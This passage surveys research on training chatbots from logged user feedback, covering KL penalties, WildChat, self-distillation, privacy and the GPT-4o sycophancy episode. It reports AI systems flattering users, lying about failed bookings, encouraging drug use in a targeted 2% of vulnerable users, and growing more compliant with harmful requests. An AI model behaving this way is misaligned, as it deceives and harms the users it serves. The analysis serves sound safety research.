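Value estimates are still useful for choosing between replies that a model already tends to write. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) used them to train Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. They trained a value model on logs to predict 39 signals of user behavior, such as gaining an insight, complaining or returning within a week. They then had Ash write alternatives to its weakest logged replies,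 scored these with the value model and trained Ash to prefer the best to the worst. A reference model limited how far training could change Ash's replies.

In simulated conversations, this method performed as well as one that kept generating and scoring new replies throughout training, and it used about one seventeenth of the computing time. The slower method also made replies more than twice as long without adding much content. Zhu and colleagues point out that their faster method can only reweight behavior that the chatbot already shows, and that a reward that is safe for choosing between the chatbot's existing replies may not be safe to optimize freely. The reference model was not a complete safeguard, because one of the five training formulas that used it still produced a chatbot that repeated a filler word.

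Zhu and colleagues tested one version on real users for three weeks, with about 6,700 people in each group. The share who returned the next day rose by 2.15 percentage points, and the share who returned after a week rose by 2.60. By these measures, the bot improved on the system it was meant to replace, unlike the bots from 2020. They did not measure whether users' symptoms improved.

### What if the reference model is unsafe?

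A KL penalty is a safeguard only if the reference model is safe. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes one purpose of the penalty as staying close to a "known safe policy", but developers often use a reference model that has only learned to write fluently. Jaques and colleagues removed profanity from their chat log, but the penalty pulled their bots towards language models trained on Reddit and film scripts.

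The mathematics shows what the penalty preserves. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the best policy under the standard objective is a tilted version of the reference model:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful reply 2% of the time, and β is 1. If harmful and harmless replies earn the same reward, the trained model will also give the harmful reply 2% of the time. If users' approval raises the harmful reply's reward to two points above the others, its share rises to about 13%. If a safety reward lowers it to two points below the others, its share falls to about 0.3%. The share reaches zero only if the reference model gives that reply zero probability, which is rare for a language model.

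*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that once a model has reached the best policy under a KL penalty, any further reduction in bad outputs must lower its score. The penalty then makes it harder for a developer to remove those outputs.

In Snell and colleagues' experiments with four million Reddit comments, the toxicity of a model's comments depended heavily on the reward. A filter scored harmless comments 0, moderately toxic ones −5 and toxic ones −10. A model that imitated the comments averaged −3.51. ILQL, which also stays close to its data, averaged 0 when the filter's score was the reward. When the reward was upvotes from other Reddit users, it averaged −5.00 with no variation, so the filter must have scored practically every comment as moderately toxic. These comments resembled logged ones that people had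 upvoted.

Even a safe reference model doesn't guarantee a safe result. If a reply has a probability of one in a million, raising it to 1% adds only about 0.08 to the KL divergence, because the policy is unchanged the other 99% of the time. If the reward model overrates this reply by 100 points, the gain in reward far outweighs the KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) similarly argues that a KL penalty can't fix a reward whose errors are occasionally enormous.

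The reference model may also imitate people poorly. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers a model that has learned to predict what a trusted person would do. In an unfamiliar situation, the model gives some probability to actions that this person would never take, because it can't rule them out. A policy trained for high reward can then choose those actions and behave very differently from the person while staying close to the model.

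Finally, developers measure the divergence only on the prompts they train with. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) examines a model whose training prompts all included a safety instruction. A small divergence on those prompts does not limit how much more often the model gives unsafe replies in chats without the instruction. Developers therefore have to test the trained model under the conditions in which people will use it.

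## How do current language models learn from logged chats?

Q-learning requires each user reaction to be expressed as a number, so Jaques and colleagues counted reactions such as laughter. A current language model can also use what the user wrote. If a user writes "make it shorter", the model can usually produce a shorter version, and several recent methods turn such messages into training data.

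*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often users give feedback in logged chats. GPT-4o sorted the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, by type. About 27% of messages opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. In another 27%, users retried the same task with feedback, such as "i said 2000 + word", and in 5% they retried it without feedback. Only 1.25% expressed approval, since satisfied users often leave without replying.

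Users who give feedback in a follow-up message often say what was wrong, which the much rarer thumbs down doesn't show. But the 27% is a generous count. In one example, a user asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world and then how its social classes see the habit. Jin and colleagues count the second question as feedback on the first answer, although the user may just have been curious.

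### What the public logs contain

WildChat is a collection of chats from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. The original million conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024. According to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a larger release extends to July 2025, contains no ratings and leaves out conversations flagged as toxic.

The data need a lot of cleaning. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cut 838,000 public WildChat conversations to 301,000 by removing duplicates, non-English conversations and queries copied from templates. WildChat identifies each "user" by a scrambled network address, which several people may share. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) dropped 677,000 conversations from addresses that looked shared or unusually busy. Its main analysis also left out everything after August 2024 because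 of huge spikes in activity that didn't look like conversation.

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes the other large source, LMSYS-Chat-1M, as a set of a million conversations with 25 models. Many of the conversations come from Chatbot Arena, where people go to compare models. LMSYS-Chat-1M's conversations are shorter than WildChat's and include more trick questions and vague tasks, so WildChat is probably the better guide to what people want from a chatbot.

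### When users complain, and whether it helps

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi hand-labelled the user messages in 109 conversations from both sources. Feedback made up more than half of the messages in later turns, and praise was rare. They then had GPT-4o-mini do the labelling. Even with their improved instructions, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. Jin and colleagues used a different model and different categories, but their percentages may contain similar errors.

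Praise was a risky signal because many of the LMSYS prompts that led to it were jailbreak attempts, which try to get a model to ignore its safety rules, and the users were praising the model for complying. A developer who rewards every praised reply would reward those compliant replies too. Complaints looked safer in one respect. Refusals made up less than 3% of replies and were about as common before praise as before complaints, so users were mostly complaining about poor answers.

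Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They took 20,000 conversations in which a user had complained and had GPT-4o-mini write a better reply to the original request. In one version it could use the complaint, and in the other it saw only the request. They then trained two older models, each with 7 billion parameters, to imitate the new replies. MT-Bench tests models on 80 short questions, and WildBench on longer and more detailed requests from real users:

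| Replies used for training (WildChat) | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Written from the request alone | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Written with the complaint as well | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped on the short questions and hurt on the harder ones. With LMSYS data, it also hurt both models on WildBench, and it helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench.

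One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that training on replies written with the user's complaint teaches the model to guess at unspoken wishes. Suppose someone asks for a summary and then wants it shorter. Training pairs the shorter reply with the first request, which didn't mention length. Guessing may help with a vague question, but a detailed request already contains the instructions, and a model that guesses may follow them less closely. A reward model's scores fit this explanation. When it scored replies against the original WildChat request alone, those written with the complaint beat those written without it only 9% of the time. Even when it took the complaint into account, they won only 44% of the time.

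Complaints were not much use for finding the models' weak points either. On WildBench, training on new replies to randomly chosen requests worked at least as well as training on new replies to requests that had led to complaints. Most of the improvement probably came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than the two being trained.

### Rewriting replies and scoring them for a particular user

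For their approach, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), Jin and colleagues at Meta did not use a stronger model to write the replies. They kept the users' messages from WildChat but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama-3.1-8B, the model they wanted to train. This makes the replies on-policy at the start of training, but a user's complaint about ChatGPT's reply may not fit Llama's. For example, the complaint "i said 2000 + word" would be wrong if ChatGPT's essay was too short but Llama's was long enough.

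A language model summarises each user's past messages as up to five preferences. In a sample of 5,000 users, half preferred full answers and 36% preferred concise ones, so a model trained on average approval would disappoint many of them.

The first RLHI method, user-guided rewrites, uses the complaints. Llama revises its reply in light of the follow-up, and the revised and original replies form a pair, with the revision marked as better. Training then maximises

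log σ( β [ log π(y⁺ | x, p) / π_ref(y⁺ | x, p) − log π(y⁻ | x, p) / π_ref(y⁻ | x, p) ] )

where y⁺ is the revision, y⁻ the original reply, x the conversation and p the summary of the user's preferences. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The objective increases as the revision becomes more likely relative to the original reply, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model, π_ref.

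The second method, user-based rewards, also works for requests that nobody followed up. Llama generates 64 replies to a request, and a reward model scores them with the user's preferences in its prompt. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies form the training pair. Llama keeps generating new replies as it learns, so this is "online" training in the reward-model sense.

Jin and colleagues tested the models on the held-out conversations of 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 model judged whether each user would prefer the new reply or the one ChatGPT had originally given. They also used AlpacaEval 2.0, which has no particular user in mind:

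| Training | Wins against ChatGPT's logged replies | Wins on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Replies written again without the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| User-guided rewrites | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without the user's preferences | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| User-based rewards | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Both methods worked, but the comparisons suggest that users' feedback accounted for only part of the gain. Rewrites added roughly 20 points in the first test, and about 14 of those remained when Llama wrote its new replies without seeing the user's complaint. On AlpacaEval, knowing the user's preferences added about one point to a gain of 57. Ten people who judged a sample of replies preferred the two RLHI models to the untrained Llama in 73% and 74% of comparisons, but they didn't judge the versions without user feedback.

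The quality filters made a larger difference. One discards a revision if the reward model scores it below the original. Others discard pairs whose two replies have very different scores or whose rejected reply is short, which tends to mean the request was vague. With the filters, rewrites gained 23.4 points on the user-based test and 17.7 on the standard ones, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 without them.

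Jin and colleagues list harmful and inconsistent feedback among the things that need filtering out. Filtering with a reward model may protect against some bad requests, but the reward model's mistakes then affect what the system learns. Using data from many users is a simpler safeguard against depending on a few people's tastes. Jin and colleagues found that conversations from 1,268 users produced a better model than the same amount of data from ten.

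### Comparing probabilities before and after the complaint

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, called self-distillation, that uses neither the rewriting nor the reward model. The model learns from what it would have done if it had known the user's next message.

One of their examples is a user who writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user objects: "I said YES or NO only." The training program now puts the objection into the prompt, labelled as a future message, and has the same model calculate how likely each word of its old answer is. For the i-th word piece, the training signal is

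A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

where x is the conversation up to the request, o is the user's follow-up and y_<i is the part of the answer that comes before y_i. Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 80% without the objection and has one of 10% with it. Its signal is log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, so training makes the comma much less likely. If "YES" itself goes from 90% to 95%, its signal is only 0.05, and training hardly changes it.

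A thumbs down would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct "YES". The method can also ignore irrelevant messages. When a user followed a request for an email with "What is 27×4?", the signals were close to zero, because the question has nothing to do with how to write the email. When a user wanted an email made more formal, the signals were strongly negative for words like "Hey".

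Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations, which an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. All four models scored higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training. Qwen3-4B gained the most, rising from 37.9% to 46.1%, and Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The other two gained about one point each. Scores for following precise instructions, such as a word limit, rose by 0.2 to 1.3 points.

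Qwen3-4B's score on a set of hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The larger Qwen3-8B improved on these prompts when it learned from the selected conversations, but its score fell from 14.0 to 13.4 when it learned from a random sample of WildChat. The smaller model may have been worse at inferring feedback from users' follow-up messages, and random conversations contain less feedback.

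### Learning only some of what the user asks for

Self-distillation uses the whole follow-up message, even parts that are irrelevant to the first request. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (August 2026), Li, Pan and colleagues split each message into separate points and sort these into three groups. One of their examples is a message that corrects a fact, asks for a kitchen analogy and requests a poem about something else. The correction is a "Fix" because every valid answer to the original question has to get the fact right. The analogy is a "Spec", a refinement that a good answer doesn't need. The poem is a "Null" because it doesn't help with the original question.

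The system learns from the Fixes and the Specs, but not from the Nulls. One set of added weights learns the Fixes by self-distillation, with a penalty for moving away from what the model would have written without feedback. A second set learns from the Specs when to revise the first model's reply. Given the request and that reply, it outputs either "KEEP" or "APPLY" with a short instruction for one revision.

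In real chats, only about a fifth of the points were Fixes, while around 43% were Specs and 38% were Nulls. This breakdown may help explain why Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they trained models to meet every kind of complaint by default.

The method raised Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 44.5% to 47.7% and its score for following precise instructions from 82.6% to 86.4%. When Li and colleagues taught Fixes and Specs in the same way, nearly all of this gain disappeared. When they left out examples of when to leave a reply alone, the instruction score fell to 72.2%, because the model revised replies that already did what the user had asked.

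Li and colleagues also tried ordinary self-distillation on the same 15,000 examples, and Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score fell from 44.5% to 41.8%. Kleine Buening and colleagues had reported a gain for the same model. The second experiment wasn't an exact repetition of the first, because the two used different selections from WildChat and Li and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights. Still, the different results suggest that the gains from self-distillation depend on details that a developer could easily get wrong.

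Experiments with simulated users probably make learning from logged chats look easier than it is. A language model that reviewed the feedback rated 97% of simulated users' messages as relevant, specific and usable, compared with 50% of real users' messages. Kongsilp used a different model to label reactions from the same collection of real chats, and it classified about half of them as unclear.

### Why another model's conversations can still help

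Most of these logs record conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rather than with the models being trained, so they give poor coverage of what those models would say. Inverse propensity scoring is also impossible, because the probabilities with which ChatGPT chose its words are unavailable.

Training a model to copy the logged replies can make it worse. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate them, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Some of the replies came from weaker models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

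The successful methods use less of the log. RLHI uses only the users' messages. Llama generates new replies and a reward model compares them, so there is no need to estimate the quality of Llama's replies from ChatGPT's. The users' messages provide realistic requests and evidence of what people want, and neither depends much on which chatbot they were using.

Self-distillation uses the logged replies without needing a rating of their overall quality. It calculates how the user's follow-up changes the new model's own probabilities at each point in the old reply. What the model learns can then carry over to replies that aren't in the log. For example, a model that learns not to add an explanation after "YES" in ChatGPT's answer will probably also leave it out of its own.

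There is no guarantee that this will work. Li and colleagues derive a limit on the error from using logged replies in place of the model's own:

‖g_log − g_own‖ ≤ 2G · D

Here g_log and g_own are the updates the two kinds of replies would produce, and G is the size of the largest update any partial reply can produce. D measures how different the two sets of partial replies are, from 0 if they are distributed identically to 1 if they don't overlap. If D is 0.1, the error is at most 0.2G. If D is 1, the limit is 2G, which adds no information because two updates of size G can't differ by more than that.

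Repeated batch learning would narrow this gap, because each new log would contain the latest model's replies. Li and colleagues tried two rounds with simulated users, and the average score rose from 49.2 to 53.1 and then to 54.9. They didn't test whether an older model's replies to the second batch of tasks would have worked as well. Jin and colleagues expect large gains from repeatedly updating a deployed model, but their experiments used a fixed log.

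### Did anyone measure safety?

None of these four studies tested whether its trained models became more willing to help with harmful requests. Liu and colleagues measured the toxicity of users' prompts, not of the models they trained. RLHI's rewriting instructions tell the model to follow safety guidelines even if the user wants otherwise, but Jin and colleagues report no safety benchmark. Kleine Buening and colleagues found no change on a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. They acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from an attack.

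Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) report a worrying result from the most relevant safety test, in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. They repeatedly trained Qwen3-14B by self-distillation on 20 harmful requests that it initially refused or answered safely. The feedback came from simulated users instructed to accept refusals, one of whom thanked the model for its "clear and firm response". Even so, the model's rate of compliance with unseen harmful requests rose from 31% to as much as 55% when it trained on its own replies, and reached 64% when the training replies came from the version that had the user's feedback in its prompt.

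This doesn't fit the usual explanation for harm from user feedback, since nobody rewarded the model for complying. When the feedback was always "Excellent", compliance reached 97% in one version of the training. With "Do not help with my request", compliance stayed about the same or fell.

The experiment was much narrower than training on an ordinary log. All 20 training requests were harmful, and the reported scores come from when the models were at their worst during training. Randomly generated harmless requests didn't cause the problem, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues found particular harmless requests that did. Mixing random harmless requests with the harmful ones didn't prevent the problem. The public version of WildChat excludes flagged conversations, but a company's own log will contain harmful requests and polite reactions to refusals. A developer who uses self-distillation should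 therefore test after every round whether the model complies with harmful requests.

In these experiments, each updated model supplied the targets for its own next update, as in the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues. The selective method instead takes its targets from a frozen copy of the original model. This might stop small errors from building up, but nobody has tested whether it does.

### The privacy cost of keeping logs

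Filtering, relabelling and testing all require a company to store people's conversations. RLHI also requires linking each person's chats over time to work out their preferences. WildChat's users at least had a clear warning, as *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) quotes a pop-up in which they agreed that "my data may be published or shared".

The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda shows what can happen without such a warning. Its developer, Scatter Lab, released it in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The company had built it from private messages on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. People had uploaded these messages to Scatter Lab's other apps, including Science of Love, which analysed couples' chats. Lee Luda made hateful remarks about minorities, and users complained that it was revealing personal details. Scatter Lab withdrew it after about three weeks.

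In April 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, then about $93,000. It found that the company had used about 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 people without removing or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. The company's chatbot, Lee Luda, selected its replies from about 100 million real sentences written by women in their twenties, so private text could reach strangers unchanged. The privacy policy of the older apps that had collected the messages mentioned "new service development" and treated logging in as consent. The commission ruled that users could not have expected this to cover a chatbot.

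Large providers now ask more openly for permission to train on chats, but many rely on users leaving a default setting unchanged. In 2025, OpenAI could train on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, but it excluded business accounts by default. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats, with the switch already set to "on". It keeps chats for up to five years if the user agrees and for 30 days if the user declines. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but doesn't remove its effect on models already trained on it.

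## Does learning from logs prevent flattery and manipulation?

A log cleared of abuse still records the approval of sincere users, many of whom like replies that flatter them or keep them talking. If the developer rewards the bot for that approval, it will produce more such replies.

### Rewarding replies that keep people talking

Logs from Meta's BlenderBot 3 provide a fairly clean example of learning from logs, because nobody was talking to the bot while it trained on them. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) used 3.1 million of the bot's replies to test whether users' ordinary reactions could replace ratings. It tried several definitions of a good reply. The simplest counted any reply the user answered. Others required the user's next message to have at least 20 words, or at least five words and a positive or joyful tone.

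For each definition, they trained a reranker, a small model that predicts whether a reply will count as good. A version of BlenderBot with 3 billion parameters wrote 20 candidate replies, and the reranker picked one. Crowdworkers compared the picks with the ordinary bot's replies, and GPT-3.5 labelled any that were controversial or unfriendly:

| What the reranker rewarded | Lead over the ordinary bot (percentage points) | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
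|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary bot) | none | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any further message from the user | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A next message of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A positive next message of at least five words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| A joyful next message of at least five words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Pang and colleagues suggest that the bot rewarded for any further message was provoking people into answering. That reward counts an angry answer as a success, so it did not steer the reranker away from replies that start arguments. The percentages are all multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 replies per version, so the rise from 17% to 24.5% may represent only 15 replies.

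The 20-word reward is more worrying, because crowdworkers preferred replies from the version trained with it by the widest margin, even though more of those replies were unfriendly. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers' comparisons would have released that version.

Rewarding joy halved the share of controversial replies, but the study didn't measure flattery or agreement with mistaken users. Both are worth checking because *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth raised models' error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user had stated a belief. Those models were trained directly for warmth, not rewarded for users' joy, but rewarding joy could easily have a similar effect.

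For companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners, engagement is close to the purpose of the product. Pang and colleagues found that rewarding engagement has side effects, and they contrast this finding with a 2023 project by Irvine and colleagues that optimised replies for engagement, using measures such as how often users asked for a different reply.

People had noticed the danger earlier. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that OpenAI once supplied the language model for the companion app Replika. Many users fell in love with their Replikas, and some were distraught when the app began charging for erotic messages. Gretchen Krueger, who did policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back presented risks, and that some harm to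 users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

In a later study, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* stresses that these are correlations. Lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. Even so, a reward for time spent would be highest for the users who, on average, were doing worst.

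In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General, a group of state attorneys general raised concerns about sycophantic outputs with 13 companies, including the makers of Replika and the companion apps Chai, Character and Nomi. Sycophantic outputs flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy involved GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, which OpenAI had trained offline and tested before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had issued five major updates to the model in about a year. Each update was a round of repeated batch learning that used weighted reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies.

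The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in the reward weights can change which reply scores higher. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 10% of the total, the honest reply scores 0.77 and the flattering one 0.63. At 50%, the honest reply scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75. The flattering reply scores higher whenever approval makes up more than a third of the total.

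OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company's account includes no experiment that removed only the ratings reward. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that investigated the failure concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

The update had generally scored well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, but none of them tracked sycophancy. It had also passed the safety tests that could block a release, which focused mostly on harm by malicious users. In a small A/B test, users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

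The main doubts came from people who had spent time talking to the model. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. The company released HH anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

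The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained about absurd flattery. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

That earlier version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept it to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases. The cases alone also don't show how much the chatbot contributed to each crisis.

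User approval had also shaped GPT-4o well before April. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved Too*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on their choices. People inside the company credited the model with large increases in daily users. But ziyunli's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes a Journal passage reporting that early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning.

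Courts may eventually reveal more about how OpenAI approved these updates. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded the company's records on sycophancy and user retention. Eight states sued in October. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) explains that the states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) likewise alleges that the company built GPT-4o to maximise engagement.

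These are allegations. The published accounts of the April decision support the conclusion that OpenAI trusted favourable usage figures over its own testers' objections, but they don't show that it wanted users to become dependent.

### How much of the flattery comes from feedback?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how training on human preferences can turn a mild bias into a stronger one. Suppose a model endorses the user's stated belief in a share p of its replies to some prompt, and those replies earn Δ more reward on average than the others. With a KL penalty of strength β, their first-order result amounts to

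change in p ≈ p (1 − p) Δ / β

If the model agrees 30% of the time, agreement earns an extra 0.5 in reward and β is 1, the rate of agreement rises by about 10 percentage points. The extra reward can come from raters who slightly prefer agreement. The formula is the same whether their judgements are collected live or taken from a log.

Researchers disagree about how much this mechanism matters. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found that preference datasets reward flattering the user, and another, of 17 models, that found that alignment training amplifies sycophancy. It also cites evidence of sycophancy in models trained only to predict text, though a later test on OpenAI's base models did not reproduce this.

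*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) argues that sycophancy arises mainly before preference training, from the text models are first trained on and the example replies they learn to imitate. The paper tracks models with fully public training data through every stage of training. It also argues that blaming preferences shifts responsibility from developers to users, although developers tend to profit from the extra engagement.

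Both explanations can be partly right. A model may learn to flatter from text, and users' approval may then strengthen the tendency. *Don't Blame The Preferences* studies open training pipelines, which don't include ChatGPT's ratings reward, so it can't show what happened to GPT-4o. That model became noticeably more sycophantic after a single update, which suggests that late training can matter a great deal. But if the starting model already flatters people, removing user ratings won't stop it, and a KL penalty will help preserve the flattery.

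### Manipulation learned from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether repeated batch learning could teach a chatbot something worse than flattery. In each round, the latest version of the chatbot talked to simulated users, who gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round, training made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the test situations.

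Other language models played the users. Williams and colleagues designed four situations in which a harmful reply could earn approval:

| Situation | Why the user approved | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy-style chatbot about a temptation, such as drug use | The user wants encouragement | To encourage the behavior |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | The user can't see the failure | To lie about the booking or talk the user out of it |
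| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user enjoys it at first and gives better ratings afterwards | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question | The user wants agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

In these first tests every user rewarded bad replies, which is implausible for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made most therapy users prefer sound advice and only a few approve of harmful encouragement. Even when those few were 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and give them that encouragement, while treating everyone else properly.

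Even a small minority is enough because a chatbot can please more users by treating that minority differently. If 98 users like honest advice and two like encouragement to take drugs, a chatbot that gives everyone honest advice pleases 98 people, and one that encourages everyone pleases two. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can please all 100 by giving each group what it likes. In the experiment, the chatbot could tell them apart using users' background descriptions, and the result held even without any mention that the vulnerable users were gullible.

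Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and they showed none when 2% of users were vulnerable. They missed the problem because the harmful replies depended on cues that the benchmark questions didn't contain. A hostile user might plant such a hidden trigger on purpose, but here it developed without an attacker.

Williams and colleagues then tried two safeguards that learning from logs makes possible. The first, mixing safety examples into every round of training, did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy conversations, even when those examples made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer might have thought the model had become safer.

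The second safeguard used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations in which it judged the chatbot's behaviour harmful. This often reduced the harm, but it backfired in the booking conversations. The chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to discourage the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter rarely flagged this as harmful. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned to produce them from the borderline cases that remained.

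The researchers instructed some simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment shows how such feedback affects training, not how often real people give it. They concede that the advice situation, where harmful choices reliably lead to good experiences, is unrealistic. Repeating the study with real people would mean repeatedly exposing them to manipulative chatbots, which would be expensive and hard to justify ethically.

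They cite as partial support a study by Wen and colleagues, in which preference training taught models to mislead real paid raters about whether answers were correct. A paid rater is also harder to target than a user, because the model usually has no information about the rater. A user reveals a lot during a conversation, and a chatbot with memory may have even more information. More recent research on sycophancy has tended to examine which stage of training causes it, so the finding about the vulnerable 2% still rests mainly on simulation.

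### Exploring one release at a time

The chatbot in this experiment never updated during a conversation and explored only through the ordinary randomness of its replies. This was enough for it to learn what succeeded with users, because its behavior varied slightly in each round and training carried the successful variations into the next.

A KL penalty may not stop this drift, because it still lets well-rewarded replies become more likely. Suppose a manipulative reply has a probability of 0.1%, and one round of training multiplies its odds by 5. Its probability is then still only 0.5%, which a test could easily miss. If each release becomes the reference model for the next, the probability rises to 2.4%, 11%, 38% and 76% over the next four rounds. If the developer keeps the original reference model throughout, the reply's probability under the best policy stays at 0.5%, but the model also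 has less freedom to improve. Real training rarely reaches the best policy exactly, so these figures only illustrate how small steps can add up.

Testing several versions on users is also exploration, even if no rating enters the training. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's engineers created many candidates for the April update, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tried those on users. The version called HH stood out because people liked it and came back. If candidates differ in how much they flatter, choosing the most popular one will tend to select for flattery, and the engineers will build the next candidates on that version.

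Repeated batches do leave more time between updates. A company that retrains every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, could complete five updates in about a day. OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o took about a year. That was long enough to build a test for sycophancy, but the company didn't have one.

### Can users expose what tests miss?

OpenAI's failure also shows why developers want feedback from the public. Offline tests and expert reviews did not stop HH's release, but users' complaints led OpenAI to withdraw it within days. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and that real use helps it notice subtle changes in tone or style. Pang and colleagues make a similar argument for repeated deployment. Most of their rerankers made the bot ask more questions, and they suggest that feedback on the new version could correct this if it now asks too many.

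Users are much better at reporting replies that annoy them than harmful replies they enjoy. Some of the first warnings about ChatGPT came in March 2025 as enthusiastic emails to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders. The writers said the chatbot understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. A system that learned from ratings or return visits would have counted those conversations as successes. OpenAI was not then searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

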